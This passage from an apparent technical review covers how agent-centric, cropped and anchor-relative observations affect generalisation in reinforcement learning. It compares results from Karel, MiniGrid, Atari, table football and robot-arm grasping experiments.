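Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2022), in *Path of Destruction*, tested window size without reinforcement learning. They took 50 human-designed Zelda levels of 7 by 11 tiles, replaced the tiles one at a time with random ones, and trained a network to reverse each change. Starting from random tiles, the network could then "repair" its way to a new level. Its input was a window centred on the tile in question. They generated 10,000 levels with each trained network and counted a playable level as unique if it differed by at least 10% of its tiles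 from the original levels and from the other generated ones:

| Window | Playable | Playable and unique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 by 5 | 38.0% | 37.8% |
| 9 by 9 | 53.9% | 28.6% |
| 15 by 15 | 86.8% | 18.3% |

The network produced playable levels more than twice as often with the largest window as with the smallest, but about four fifths of them were near-copies, while almost all the playable levels made with the smallest window were new. Siper and colleagues describe the 15 by 15 window as a full view, although it misses up to three of the map's 11 columns when it is centred near either end.

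As in RandomMazes, a small window did not make up for too few training levels. A network with a 5 by 5 window, trained on a single original level, still copied. It produced playable levels 83.8% of the time but unique ones only 14.4% of the time.

### Two effects with different uses

Centring and cropping seem to correct different failures. Centring lets a network reuse what it learns in one part of the map everywhere else, so it can help even when the agent is tested in the same room it trained in. Centring should matter most in games like Solarfox, where the right action depends on relative positions.

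A smaller window should help most when a policy could otherwise memorise the training levels, as seems to have happened in Zelda. How much it harms performance also depends on the game, because it may hide information the policy needs. In Maze, policies with the smallest window scored less than half as much as those with the full view at the training size.

Centring with padding hides nothing, so it is a reasonable first step in any game with one clear player. Choosing how far to crop is harder, and scores on the training levels are a poor guide, since the full view did best on the training maps in both Dungeon and Maze.

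The evidence for this division is still indirect. Hill and colleagues did not test new layouts, and the agents in the window experiments built levels instead of playing them. None of these studies tested a small view that stays still, such as one showing only the quarter of the map the player is in. Testing one would show whether hiding the rest of the level helps without centring.

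## Local views on much larger maps, and where memory is needed

Level-building agents that saw only a small window of the map often did better on larger maps than agents that saw all of it. Rajabpour and colleagues tested a much bigger jump in map size with navigation policies, which they trained on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells and tested on grids of 100 by 100.

### From 12 by 12 cells to 100 by 100

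The tasks come from *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) and take place in Karel, a grid world with walls and markers. The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker or put one down. In StairClimber, it climbs a staircase to reach a marker. In Maze, it looks for a marker in a random maze. In TopOff, it adds a marker wherever there already is one. In FourCorner, it collects a marker from each corner of the grid. In Harvester, it collects a marker from every cell. The maximum score for each task is 1.

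Some policies received the whole grid, while others received only four yes-or-no inputs, indicating whether the cells ahead, to the left and to the right were clear and whether the agent's own cell contained a marker. The restricted view is an extreme form of agent-centric observation, since it is turned to the agent's heading and cropped to its own cell and three neighbours.

| Policy | Map | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
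| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole grid, convolutional network | Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| | 100 by 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Local view, recurrent network | Small | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| | 100 by 100 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Local view and last action, small network | Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| | 100 by 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
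| Local view, short program | Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| | 100 by 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Rajabpour and colleagues trained only the small network, which had a hidden layer of 32 units, and averaged its scores over 30 runs. The other scores are averages of five runs by Trivedi and colleagues, whose LEAPS method searched for the short programs.

The small network kept a perfect score on four of the five tasks. Its Maze result is striking because training used only five mazes, with the marker in every possible position. In RandomMazes, which has a 9 by 9 window, even 1,000 training mazes left a large gap. The two games differ in many ways, but the size of the input probably matters. Four yes-or-no answers have 16 combinations, and five possible last actions raise the number of inputs to 80. With so few inputs and no other memory, a policy has little information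 to tell the five mazes apart.

The convolutional network's scores of 0.00 on the 100 by 100 versions of StairClimber and Maze reflect a failure to learn on the large maps, not a failure to transfer to them. A network that flattens its feature maps cannot accept a larger grid, so Trivedi and colleagues retrained it from scratch on these maps. A likely reason it failed is that an untrained agent almost never finds a marker in such a large space. None of these experiments tested whether a policy that had learned from the whole grid of a small map could play a large one.

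### Why a local rule can ignore the size of the map

Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that an agent with the local view can learn a strategy such as following the right-hand wall. They don't report which rule their policies learned, but the small network's inputs are enough for this one:

| Cell to the right | Cell ahead | Last action | Next action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Either | Anything except a right turn | Turn right |
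| Either | Clear | Right turn | Move |
| Blocked | Clear | Any | Move |
| Blocked | Blocked | Any | Turn left |

The rule doesn't refer to coordinates or maze size. In a maze without loops, it leads the agent down every corridor and back, so the agent must eventually reach the marker, and a larger maze only takes longer. A 100 by 100 maze has fewer than 10,000 open cells, and the agent crosses between two neighbouring cells at most once in each direction. That makes fewer than 20,000 moves, each preceded by at most two turns, so the agent needs fewer than 60,000 of the 100,000 steps the test allowed.

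The rule can produce a very long route, so a perfect score doesn't imply a short one. A policy that sees the whole maze could in principle take a direct route to the marker, but it would have to learn to work out that route from the positions of all the walls.

### When two situations look the same

The wall-following rule works only because the agent knows its last action. After the agent turns right to face a side corridor, the cell it came from is on its right, and that cell is clear. If the agent didn't know its last action, it would turn right again and walk back the way it came instead of entering the corridor. This problem is called aliasing, and it occurs when two situations produce the same observation but require different actions.

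Rajabpour and colleagues illustrate aliasing with a staircase, on which an agent can have the same observation going up as going down. Aliasing also occurs within a single climb. If the staircase rises to the right with open space above it, the agent climbs a step by turning left, moving up, turning right and moving forward. After it moves up, the cells ahead and on both sides are clear, and they are still clear after it turns right. The observation is therefore the same before and after the turn, although the agent has to turn in the first case and move forward in the second. Knowing its last action resolves this, because it should turn right after moving and move forward after turning right.

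TopOff has a similar problem. The agent can tell whether its cell contains a marker but not how many, so a cell it has just topped off looks the same as one that still needs a marker. If its last action was to put down a marker, the agent should move on.

Remembering one action is not always enough. An agent going down the staircase also reaches the edge of each step by moving and finds the cells ahead and on both sides clear, just as it does when climbing, but it has to turn left instead of right. A policy that only climbs never has to tell these two situations apart.

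### The local view was not sufficient

Recurrent policies given the same four answers scored only 0.13 on the small StairClimber maps, although a recurrent network can in principle remember its last action and much more. In Maze, they scored 1.00 on small maps and 0.04 on large ones. Trivedi and colleagues did not retrain the policies for the large maps, so the drop is a failure to generalise even with a local view.

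Rajabpour and colleagues argue that recurrent networks are harder to train than simple ones. This could explain the low StairClimber score, although the network learned the small mazes perfectly. Its memory may have made transfer harder, for example by letting it recognise a training maze after a few steps and follow a memorised route. Large mazes also take far longer to solve, so the memory may have reached states that never occurred in training. Neither paper tests these explanations.

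The table therefore doesn't show how much of the small network's success came from its view. The small network also differed from the convolutional policy in its architecture and in receiving the last action as an extra input. Rajabpour and colleagues also chose its settings from 216 combinations. A fairer test would compare the local view with the whole grid using the same network, with the last action as an input in both cases.

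Such controls matter because the type of network can affect performance more than the information it receives. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained policies to control simulated robots. In most of these tasks, recurrent networks that received only part of the information outperformed memoryless networks that received all of it.

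### Why Harvester needs a longer memory

On Harvester, the small network scored 0.59 on small maps and 0.04 on large ones. Part of the drop comes from the time limit. Collecting a marker takes at least two steps, one to enter the cell and one to pick up the marker, so an agent can collect at most about 5,000 markers in the test's 10,000 steps. A 100 by 100 grid has about twice that many markers. If the score is the share of markers collected, even a perfect policy could reach only about 0.5, which is still far above the small network's 0.04.

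The main difficulty is probably the lack of memory. An obvious method is to sweep the grid row by row, turning left at the end of one row and right at the end of the next. At both ends, the cell ahead is blocked, the cells on either side are clear, and the last action is the same, so the small network has no basis for choosing which way to turn. If the agent turns the wrong way, it returns to cells it has already emptied, where nothing in its view shows where the remaining markers are. On a small grid, a wandering agent can still find many of them by chance.

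The four answers are enough if the agent can also keep track of its progress. Trivedi and colleagues hand-wrote a program that solves Harvester with the same senses. A program can do this through the line it is executing, for example with separate instructions for left-hand and right-hand turns. LEAPS did not find such a program, and the researchers note that the handwritten one is longer and more complex than most of the programs LEAPS learned from.

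### SparseMaze and the program that had a map

Rajabpour and colleagues designed SparseMaze to be difficult for neural networks. Its corridors are two cells wide, so the agent does not always have a wall beside it, and the researchers argue that it needs to remember where it has been. They trained a recurrent policy on 20 by 20 mazes and compared it with a program written by a language model:

| Policy | 20 by 20 (training size) | 100 by 100 |
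| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Synthesised program | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network did no worse on the larger mazes, so its problem was learning the task in the first place. The program came from FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to write programs, scores them and has the model improve the best ones. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search. This algorithm starts from the agent's cell and checks every cell one step away, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It keeps the cells it still has to check in a queue.

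The comparison is very unequal. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes an agent that can "jump around" between distant cells, whereas a real agent would have to walk back to each one. The published program also reads the positions of all the walls and the goal and plans the entire route before the agent moves, so it doesn't need to explore or remember what it has seen. Its perfect score doesn't show that a program would beat a network given the same observations.

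It is also unclear whether SparseMaze requires a long memory. According to the task description given to the language model, the maze is carved by depth-first search, which normally leaves no loops. If there are no loops, an agent that started beside a wall and followed it would walk down one side of each wide corridor and back along the other. The researchers list settings for a small network with only the last action, the design that succeeded in Maze, but they report no score for it in SparseMaze.

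### Three view sizes in MiniGrid

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, the policies with the best memory were also programs, but these had to play from the same observations as the neural policies. The coding agent Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote them after reading the game's source code. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. In FourRooms, it looks for a goal in four connected rooms. In Dynamic Obstacles, it crosses a room while avoiding moving objects. In Memory, it sees an object at the start, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs:

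| Task | DQN, 5 by 5 | DQN, 7 by 7 | DQN, whole map | Program, 5 by 5 | Program, 7 by 7 | Program, whole map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FourRooms | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 87.3 | 90.7 | 4.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Memory | 49.3 | 22.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Codex wrote the programs for the 7 by 7 view and revised them once for each of the other views, without testing them in the game. Without the revision, they succeeded at most 11% of the time, because the code was written for a different input format.

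The programs' results show that even a 5 by 5 view contains enough information for these tasks if the policy remembers what it has seen. For example, the Memory program stores the first object, and the FourRooms program builds a map as it explores. DQN has no memory, but it also failed in DoorKey with the whole map in view, so lack of memory cannot be its only problem there. DoorKey gives a reward only at the goal, and adding rewards for progress raised DQN's success with the 7 by 7 view to just 12%. In Memory, DQN's best score of 49% is about what an agent would get by always reaching the end of the corridor and guessing.

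DreamerV3, a learning algorithm with recurrent memory, reached 80% success in DoorKey and FourRooms with the 7 by 7 view in all three runs, but never reached it in the Memory task. DreamerV3 differs from DQN in many other ways, so its success in the first two tasks doesn't prove that memory made the difference.

### What a smaller view costs

A comparison in BabyAI, a set of tasks with written instructions, isolates the size of the view better. All three views face the agent's heading, and the smaller ones are simply cut from the 7 by 7 view. The learned policies trained on recorded expert play and could use their last 20 steps. In GoToSeq, the agent has to go to several objects in the order given:

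| Policy | Success, 7 by 7 | Success, 5 by 5 | Success, 3 by 3 | Average steps, 7 by 7 | Average steps, 3 by 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program with memory | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 60 | 136 |
| Decision Transformer | 70.3% | 71.3% | 73.3% | 577 | 558 |
| Behaviour cloning | 52.0% | 50.3% | 41.7% | 668 | 781 |
| BEAR | 56.7% | 34.7% | 26.0% | 642 | 891 |

With the smallest view, the program still succeeded every time but took more than twice as many steps, because it had to walk around to find objects it would otherwise have seen from a distance. For behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions, and BEAR, an algorithm that learns from recorded rewards, the smaller view also lowered the success rate. The Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a sequence of past steps, did about equally well with all three views. How much a small view hurts performance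 therefore depends on how well the policy uses its memory.

Memory can also make a policy dependent on the map's size, even when its view is local. The original Dynamic Obstacles program, written for an 8 by 8 room with fixed starting positions, succeeded 84% of the time in a 16 by 16 room. In 6 by 6 and 5 by 5 rooms with random starting positions, it succeeded 15% and 19% of the time. One revision raised all three success rates to 100%, so the view was sufficient and the failures came from the program's assumptions about the room.

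### Getting stuck in loops

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained memoryless PPO policies on 9 by 9 MiniGrid maps with a single gap in a line of walls or lava. The maps changed every episode, and the final tests used 100 new ones. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, policies with a 7 by 7 view reached it on 100% of the wall maps and 76% of the lava maps, while those with a 5 by 5 view reached it on 96% and 71%.

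On the lava maps, greedy policies with the 7 by 7 view never died, but they ran out of time in 38% of episodes, and in every one of those the agent was looping. Once it returned to the same cell and heading, it repeated the same circuit. Keshari suspected this behaviour in the greedy Procgen policies. Sampling the actions reduced the timeouts to 22%, but the agent then died in 2% of episodes.

The small view was only partly responsible for the failures. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained policies with an extra reward based on the true walking distance to the goal, calculated from the whole map. The policies still received only the local view. Success on the lava maps rose to 93% with the 7 by 7 view and 89% with the 5 by 5 view. Many of the original failures therefore came from not discovering the way through during training. However, on the wall maps with a 5 by 5 view, 3 of 10 runs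 with this reward never learned the task, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

### Local, remembered and global information

The effect of a small view depends largely on where the agent can find the information that decides its next action:

| Where the information is | Examples | What the policy needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the current view | Following a wall, avoiding a nearby obstacle | A local view, sometimes with the last action |
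| In an earlier view | Memory, returning to a door, sweeping a field in Harvester | A local view and enough memory |
| In parts of the map the agent has not seen | Choosing the shortest route through a new maze | A larger view or a map |

The T-Maze, an older memory test that Tao and colleagues include in their benchmark, isolates the need for information from an earlier view. A signal at the start of a corridor shows whether the reward is up or down at the far end. Without memory, an agent can only guess which way to turn when it reaches the junction. A larger window would help only if the signal were still visible from the junction, whereas remembering a single bit is enough for a corridor of any length.

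It is often hard to tell in advance how much a task depends on hidden information. Tao and colleagues recommend comparing the scores of otherwise similar agents trained with different amounts of information. They call a task memory-improvable if the better-informed agent does clearly better. They tested three learning algorithms with memory on their benchmark, which includes mazes where the agent sees only a 3 by 2 area in front of it. All three outscored the memoryless agent but scored below the better-informed one, so memory recovered only part of the performance lost to the restricted view.

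The scoring rule can also change which row of the table a task belongs in. Karel's Maze needs only local information because any route to the marker counts and the time limit is generous. If the agent had to take the shortest route, it would need to know at the first junction what was at the far end of each corridor, and it could not learn that from the four answers or from memory of earlier steps.

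## Describing objects relative to an anchor

A cropped image loses every object outside the window. If the agent instead receives a list of objects with coordinates, a designer can centre the observation on the player without losing any objects. Each position becomes a displacement from one chosen object, the anchor, which is usually the player. This idea is much older than deep reinforcement learning, and an early attempt to combine it with reinforcement learning went badly.

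### Pointers instead of names

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presents a program, also called Pengi, that plays the video game Pengo, in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. The program uses descriptions such as "the bee I am attacking", which can refer to a different bee from one moment to the next. A conventional program of the time would have given each bee a name such as BEE-34 and tracked it in a model of the whole board. *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988) calls Pengi's approach deictic representation, which identifies things by their relation to the agent and their role in what the agent is doing. One rule about "the bee I am attacking" works for every bee. But Agre and Chapman wrote Pengi's rules by hand, so the program didn't show that such descriptions help an agent learn.

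*The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (Finney, Gardiol and colleagues, 2002) tested this in a simulated world of coloured blocks, where the agent had to pick up a green block after clearing away anything on top of it. In one version, the agent saw every block, each with an arbitrary name. In a second, it saw only the block it was focusing on and whether its own marker was on a neighbouring block. It could move its focus, for example one block up or to a red block. Adding one block raised the number of possible observations from roughly 10 billion to 3 trillion in the first version but left it at 512 in the second.

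Agents with a pointer learned less well than agents that saw everything, and the extra block made them worse still, although the researchers had expected the pointer to make learning easier. The pointer agents did worse partly because a random exploratory action could move the focus, and "pick up" then applied to a different block. The researchers changed "pick up" to take the top block of whichever stack was in focus, and removed two actions that moved the marker or jumped to it. The pointer agents then learned as fast as the others in the smaller world and slightly faster in the larger one.

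The other problem was missing information. After switching its focus from the table to a red block, an agent couldn't tell whether the green block was underneath, and its past observations didn't always contain the answer. Neither problem applies to a fixed anchor with a complete list of objects, because the agent can't move the anchor and the other objects stay visible.

### Skills that carry over between levels

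In *Building Portable Options*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) gave the agent two descriptions of each situation. The problem-space description is specific to one level and might contain the room number and the agent's coordinates. The agent-space description contains sensor readings that mean the same thing in every level.

In *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012) tested an agent in 100 randomly generated levels of two to five rooms with locked doors, some of which needed a key. The agent had three light sensors on each side, which detected red light from open doors, green from keys and blue from locks, and gave higher readings at shorter distances. The agent used only these readings to learn how to fetch a key, open a lock and walk through a door, but it used the level's own coordinates to learn when to apply each skill.

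After practising in five other levels, agents learned a new level about as quickly as agents that started with perfect skills for that level. This is weaker than succeeding on an unseen level without further learning, because the agents still had to learn the order of actions in each new level. Agents that combined portable skills with skills learned for the specific level did best.

Konidaris and colleagues chose the sensors by hand and noted that researchers have little experience designing such shared descriptions. They expected most of these descriptions to be centred on the agent, but those for manipulating objects to be centred on the object.

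### Anchor-relative coordinates in a transformer

Derstroff and colleagues applied the same principle to deep reinforcement learning. Their method, ORCA, subtracts the anchor's position and velocity from those of every object and, if the anchor has a heading, rotates the result to match that heading. The anchor stays in the list of objects with a position and velocity of zero.

ORBiT combines these coordinates with a transformer, a network built from attention layers. Each object becomes a token that contains its type, relative position and relative velocity. A linear layer converts each token into 128 numbers, and three attention blocks let the tokens exchange information. The network then averages the tokens and uses the result to calculate the action probabilities and estimate the return. The order of the objects does not affect the output, and the same weights can process any number of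 objects. A simple fully connected network, by contrast, needs a fixed number of input slots and learns separate weights for each.

The policy may also need to know how two other objects are placed relative to each other, for example an enemy and a key. It can find this by subtraction, because the anchor's position cancels:

(p_enemy − p_anchor) − (p_key − p_anchor) = p_enemy − p_key.

If the enemy is at (3, 4) relative to the player and the key is at (2, 0), the enemy is at (1, 4) relative to the key. Derstroff and colleagues argue that attention can calculate whichever of these displacements the task requires. However, every displacement can also be calculated from absolute coordinates, so the anchor only changes which ones the network receives directly.

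### Scores on thirteen Atari games

Derstroff and colleagues trained policies with PPO on 13 Atari games, for 40 million frames and with five random seeds per game. To compare games, they used the human-normalised score,

(policy's score − random score) / |human score − random score|,

which is 0 for random play and 1 for human-level play. They summarised the results with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest:

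| Input | Transformer | Simple network | Convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute coordinates | 0.54 | 0.62 | – |
| Relative coordinates | 1.10 | 0.77 | – |
| Pixels | – | – | 0.69 |

Relative coordinates helped both networks, but the transformer gained far more. The scores for individual games suggest why:

| Game | Transformer, absolute | Transformer, relative | Simple network, absolute | Simple network, relative | Pixels |
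| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 10,848 | 213,542 | 1,226 | 1,265 | 2,800 |
| Boxing | −11 | 90 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 217 | 2,449 | 2,399 | 3,643 | 3,907 |
| Tennis | 12 | 18 | 8 | 22 | −6 |
| Amidar | 105 | 195 | 255 | 347 | 578 |
| Kangaroo | 4,946 | 3,526 | 4,344 | 3,756 | 6,188 |
| Pong | 18 | 13 | 18 | 18 | 17 |

In Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man, the transformer barely learned to play from absolute coordinates, although the simple network learned well from them. Part of the transformer's large gain therefore comes from a weak starting point. The enormous Asterix score has limited influence on the overall result, because one game accounts for only a thirteenth of the results and the interquartile mean leaves out the highest quarter.

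The transformer scored higher with relative coordinates than with absolute ones in 11 of the 13 games, although some of the differences were tiny. The exceptions were Kangaroo and Pong. In Kangaroo, a single run with absolute coordinates reached 12,680 and raised the average. The interquartile means for that game are close, at 3,435 for absolute and 3,727 for relative coordinates. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that Pong is harder without absolute positions, but this is doubtful because the simple network scored 18 with either kind of coordinates.

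The relative transformer compares less favourably with the pixel policy than the overall figures of 1.10 and 0.69 suggest. Its average score was higher in only four games (Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Tennis) and lower in eight. It also had the advantage of exact object positions from the emulator's memory, whereas the pixel policy had to learn to find the objects itself.

All these scores come from the same games the policies trained on. They show that relative coordinates can make a game easier to learn, but they don't measure how well the policies play new levels.

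### Shifted, shuffled and altered games

The researchers then changed the input or the game without retraining the policies. They shifted the game's contents within the picture, shuffled the list of objects, or altered the game itself. The table shows how much of their original performance the policies lost, again as interquartile means:

| Change | Transformer, absolute | Transformer, relative | Simple network, absolute | Simple network, relative | Pixels |
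| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted picture | 50% | 1% | 44% | 5% | 88% |
| Shuffled list | About 0% | About 0% | At least 85% | At least 85% | – |
| Altered game | 30% | 4% | 62% | 7% | 7% |

A shift does not change relative coordinates, so the small losses in the first row are only random variation between episodes. The transformer does not use the order of the list, so shuffling does not affect it with either kind of coordinates.

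The altered games are a better test because the input really changes. Each of ten games had one alteration. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the absolute transformer's score fell from 31 to 8 when the cars stopped, while the relative one's stayed at 32. In Pong, when the researchers hid the opponent, the absolute transformer's score fell from 18 to −20, while the relative one scored 14, about the same as before.

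Relative coordinates probably help in Pong because the ball's displacement from the player's paddle shows directly which way to move, so the policy relies less on the opponent's paddle. But they are not the only remedy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) found that the score of a policy with absolute object data fell from 21 to about −21 when the opponent disappeared, while policies that saw images with the background blacked out still scored 21. In the 2026 experiments, ordinary pixel policies also coped with the hidden opponent and lost only 7% across all ten alterations, so relative coordinates mostly removed a weakness of policies that use absolute object data.

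Ms. Pac-Man is the only one of the ten games whose alteration replaced the level's map, and relative coordinates did not help there. The relative transformer's score fell from 2,449 to 214, a loss of 91%, and the simple network's fell from 3,643 to 241. This loss hardly affects the overall loss of 4%, because Ms. Pac-Man accounts for a tenth of the results and the interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter. The 4% figure is therefore evidence of robustness to changes in how objects look or behave, but it provides little evidence about new layouts.

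Measuring each policy's drop from its original score also makes policies that never learned the game look robust. In Boxing, the absolute transformer scored −11 both before and after the fighters switched positions, so its measured drop was zero.

### The ball as the anchor

For table football, Derstroff and colleagues used the ball as the anchor, which fits Konidaris and Barto's expectation about manipulation tasks. Each side controls its figures with four rods. The policies learned by playing against themselves for about 6.6 billion steps on 4,096 simulated tables. Many of the tables had only some of the rods in use, which gave the policies practice in a wide range of situations.

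The researchers trained five policies of each type and paired every policy of one type with every policy of another, for 2,000 goals per pairing. The absolute transformers scored only 73 of the 50,000 goals against the relative transformers. A simple network with absolute coordinates scored 330 of 50,000 against the relative transformers.

The first result is good evidence for the ball-centred coordinates, because the two transformers were otherwise identical. But the transformers with absolute coordinates were weak opponents, scoring only 3,895 of 50,000 goals against the simple networks. The comparison with the simple networks changes more than the frame of reference, since those networks received the positions of the rods and the ball instead of a list of figures. The researchers did not train a simple network with ball-centred coordinates. All the matches took place on the table used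 in training, so they test the policies against new opponents but not in new layouts.

### What happens with the wrong anchor

The Atari and table football experiments only shifted the coordinates, because the researchers treated those anchors as having no heading. Their chase game Tag tests turned coordinates as well. The player steers around a square arena and tries to catch a fleeing target among five moving distractors, which look like the target except in colour. Two fixed objects serve as landmarks. Each policy trained for 3 million steps, and its score is the number of catches in 500 steps:

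| Anchor | Transformer | Simple network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Fixed landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |

With the player as the anchor, both networks did very well. The transformer also handled numbers of distractors it had not seen in training, making 21.9 catches with none and 22.5 with ten. The simple network could not be tested with ten because it had no slots for the extra objects. The transformer still scored 21.9 when the landmarks were removed, so its policy evidently needed little information about the player's position in the arena.

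With any of these anchors, the input stays the same when the whole scene is shifted or turned. However, a fixed landmark helped neither network, and a moving distractor made both perform worse than they did with absolute coordinates. This invariance therefore can't explain the improvement in Tag. Only the player and the target were useful anchors, and using either one gives the network the displacement between them directly.

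The poor anchors also weaken the argument that attention can calculate any displacement it needs. With a distractor as the anchor, the network could still have found the target's position relative to the player by subtraction, but it did not learn to use this information in 3 million steps. Longer training might have helped.

Derstroff and colleagues did not test a version of Tag with coordinates centred on the player but not rotated to match its heading, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rotation. Rotation probably matters here because the player's controls are relative to its heading. Without rotation, a target to the north has the same coordinates whichever way the player faces, but the player must turn left to face it from the east and right from the west.

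### Graph networks, which need no anchor

A graph network needs no anchor because it describes the relations between all pairs of objects. Each object is a node, and the connection between two nodes, called an edge, can hold the displacement p_i − p_j. The network calculates a message for each edge and combines the messages that arrive at each node. *SceneScore* (2023), which learns to judge how well objects are arranged, includes both displacement and relative orientation in its edges. Shifting the whole scene leaves every displacement unchanged, so a graph network can be unaffected by shifts, just as anchor-relative coordinates are.

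Graph networks can also handle more objects than they were trained on. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a policy trained only on problems with five blocks solved 78% of problems with 20 blocks. The edges in its graphs describe symbolic relations instead of displacements, so this is evidence for graphs in general, not for relative coordinates.

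The drawback of a graph network with displacements is that it has to build and process a separate description for each directed pair of objects. Tag has nine objects, which give 9 × 8 = 72 pairs, and with ten distractors there are 14 objects and 182 pairs. Attention also compares every pair of tokens, so the work in a transformer grows at a similar rate, but each comparison takes less compute than building and processing a description.

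*Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling* (2026) measured this cost in models of road traffic:

| Model | Memory in training | Time per training step | Average time per prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 3.28 GB | 197 ms | 43 ms |
| With descriptions of all pairs | 15.19 GB | 329 ms | 82 ms |
| DriveGATr | 6.35 GB | 264 ms | 58 ms |

DriveGATr, the paper's own design, also guarantees that its predictions shift and turn with the scene, but uses less than half the memory of the all-pairs model. Much of the extra memory use therefore depends on how the network represents the relations. An Atari game with few objects would probably need far less memory with either design.

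Some designs combine the two approaches. In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a robot learns to stack blocks using a graph network in which every object receives messages from all the others, weighted by attention.

Derstroff and colleagues did not test a graph network, so their results don't show how one would compare with a good anchor. The comparison would be most interesting in a game like Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto goals. The displacement between a box and its goal matters as much as the player's distance from either, and a single anchor can't provide all of these directly.

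In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) made a related comparison for a robot arm that learns which areas to avoid from a person's corrections. One model represented each object separately, relative to the arm's gripper. Two graph networks also had edges between the objects. The person could correct either the arm's path or the position of an object, such as a laptop that the arm should not pass over. Only the first model learned much the same rule from both kinds of correction. When the person moved the laptop, the graph networks learned to avoid too wide an area around it.

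The graph networks did better when the rule depended on what the arm was carrying. The arm had to avoid the laptop while holding an open cup but not a closed one, and the graph networks made almost no error with the closed cup. These experiments tested learned preferences instead of policies. Also, none of the rules depended on the relative positions of two objects in the scene, which is where a graph should have its clearest advantage.

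## Cameras mounted on the robot

A game's software records where every object is, so a program can centre the picture exactly on the player. A robot usually has to rely on cameras, and the designer chooses where to put them. A fixed camera beside the table gives a static view, while a camera on the robot's wrist gives an agent-centric one. In the wrist camera's picture, the gripper stays in the same place and everything else appears relative to it.

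A wrist camera also shows less of the scene. Games can avoid this by centring the picture on the agent and padding the edges, as in Hill and colleagues' grid room, but this isn't possible with a physical camera. Comparisons between cameras therefore change both the frame of reference and the visible information.

### Grasping under new conditions

In *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. Each policy received images from one camera, along with the gripper's position, how wide it was open and whether its fingers were touching anything. The gripper could move in three dimensions but not rotate, so the view from the wrist camera was centred on the gripper and cropped, but never rotated.

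After training, the researchers raised or lowered the table by 5 or 10 cm, changed the colours of the other cubes on it, or gave it one of 20 new textures. They used two learning algorithms. DrQ learns from reward. DAgger learns by imitation: the policy acts, an expert labels each situation with the right action, and the policy trains on those labels. These are the success rates under the changed conditions:

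| Algorithm | Camera | Mean | Interquartile mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAgger | Wrist | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| | Fixed | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| DrQ | Wrist | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| | Fixed | 46.6% | 46.9% |

The paper's introduction reports 92% fewer failures for imitation learning and 99% fewer for reinforcement learning, based on interquartile means. With ordinary means, which include the worst results, the reductions are 78% and 90%. Both calculations use only the three best test scores from each run, which makes every policy look better.

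The DAgger result is the clearer evidence about generalisation, because policies with either camera did about equally well in training. When there were other cubes on the table, the fixed-camera policies trained with DrQ made little progress even in training, so part of the difference comes from their failure to learn the task.

The researchers then trained a real arm to pick up a sponge by imitating 360 human demonstrations. These are average success rates, with 20 trials for each new condition:

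| Change | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Four new table heights | 70% | 26% |
| Three new sets of other objects | 52% | 23% |
| Three new table coverings | 28% | 8% |

If the table, sponge and gripper all rise together, the wrist camera's picture hardly changes, while all three move in the fixed camera's picture. A new covering changes both pictures, and even the policy using the wrist camera usually failed in that case. New heights may still have caused some of its failures, because it also received the gripper's absolute position and could have learned to close the gripper at a particular height.

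### When the wrist camera cannot see the goal

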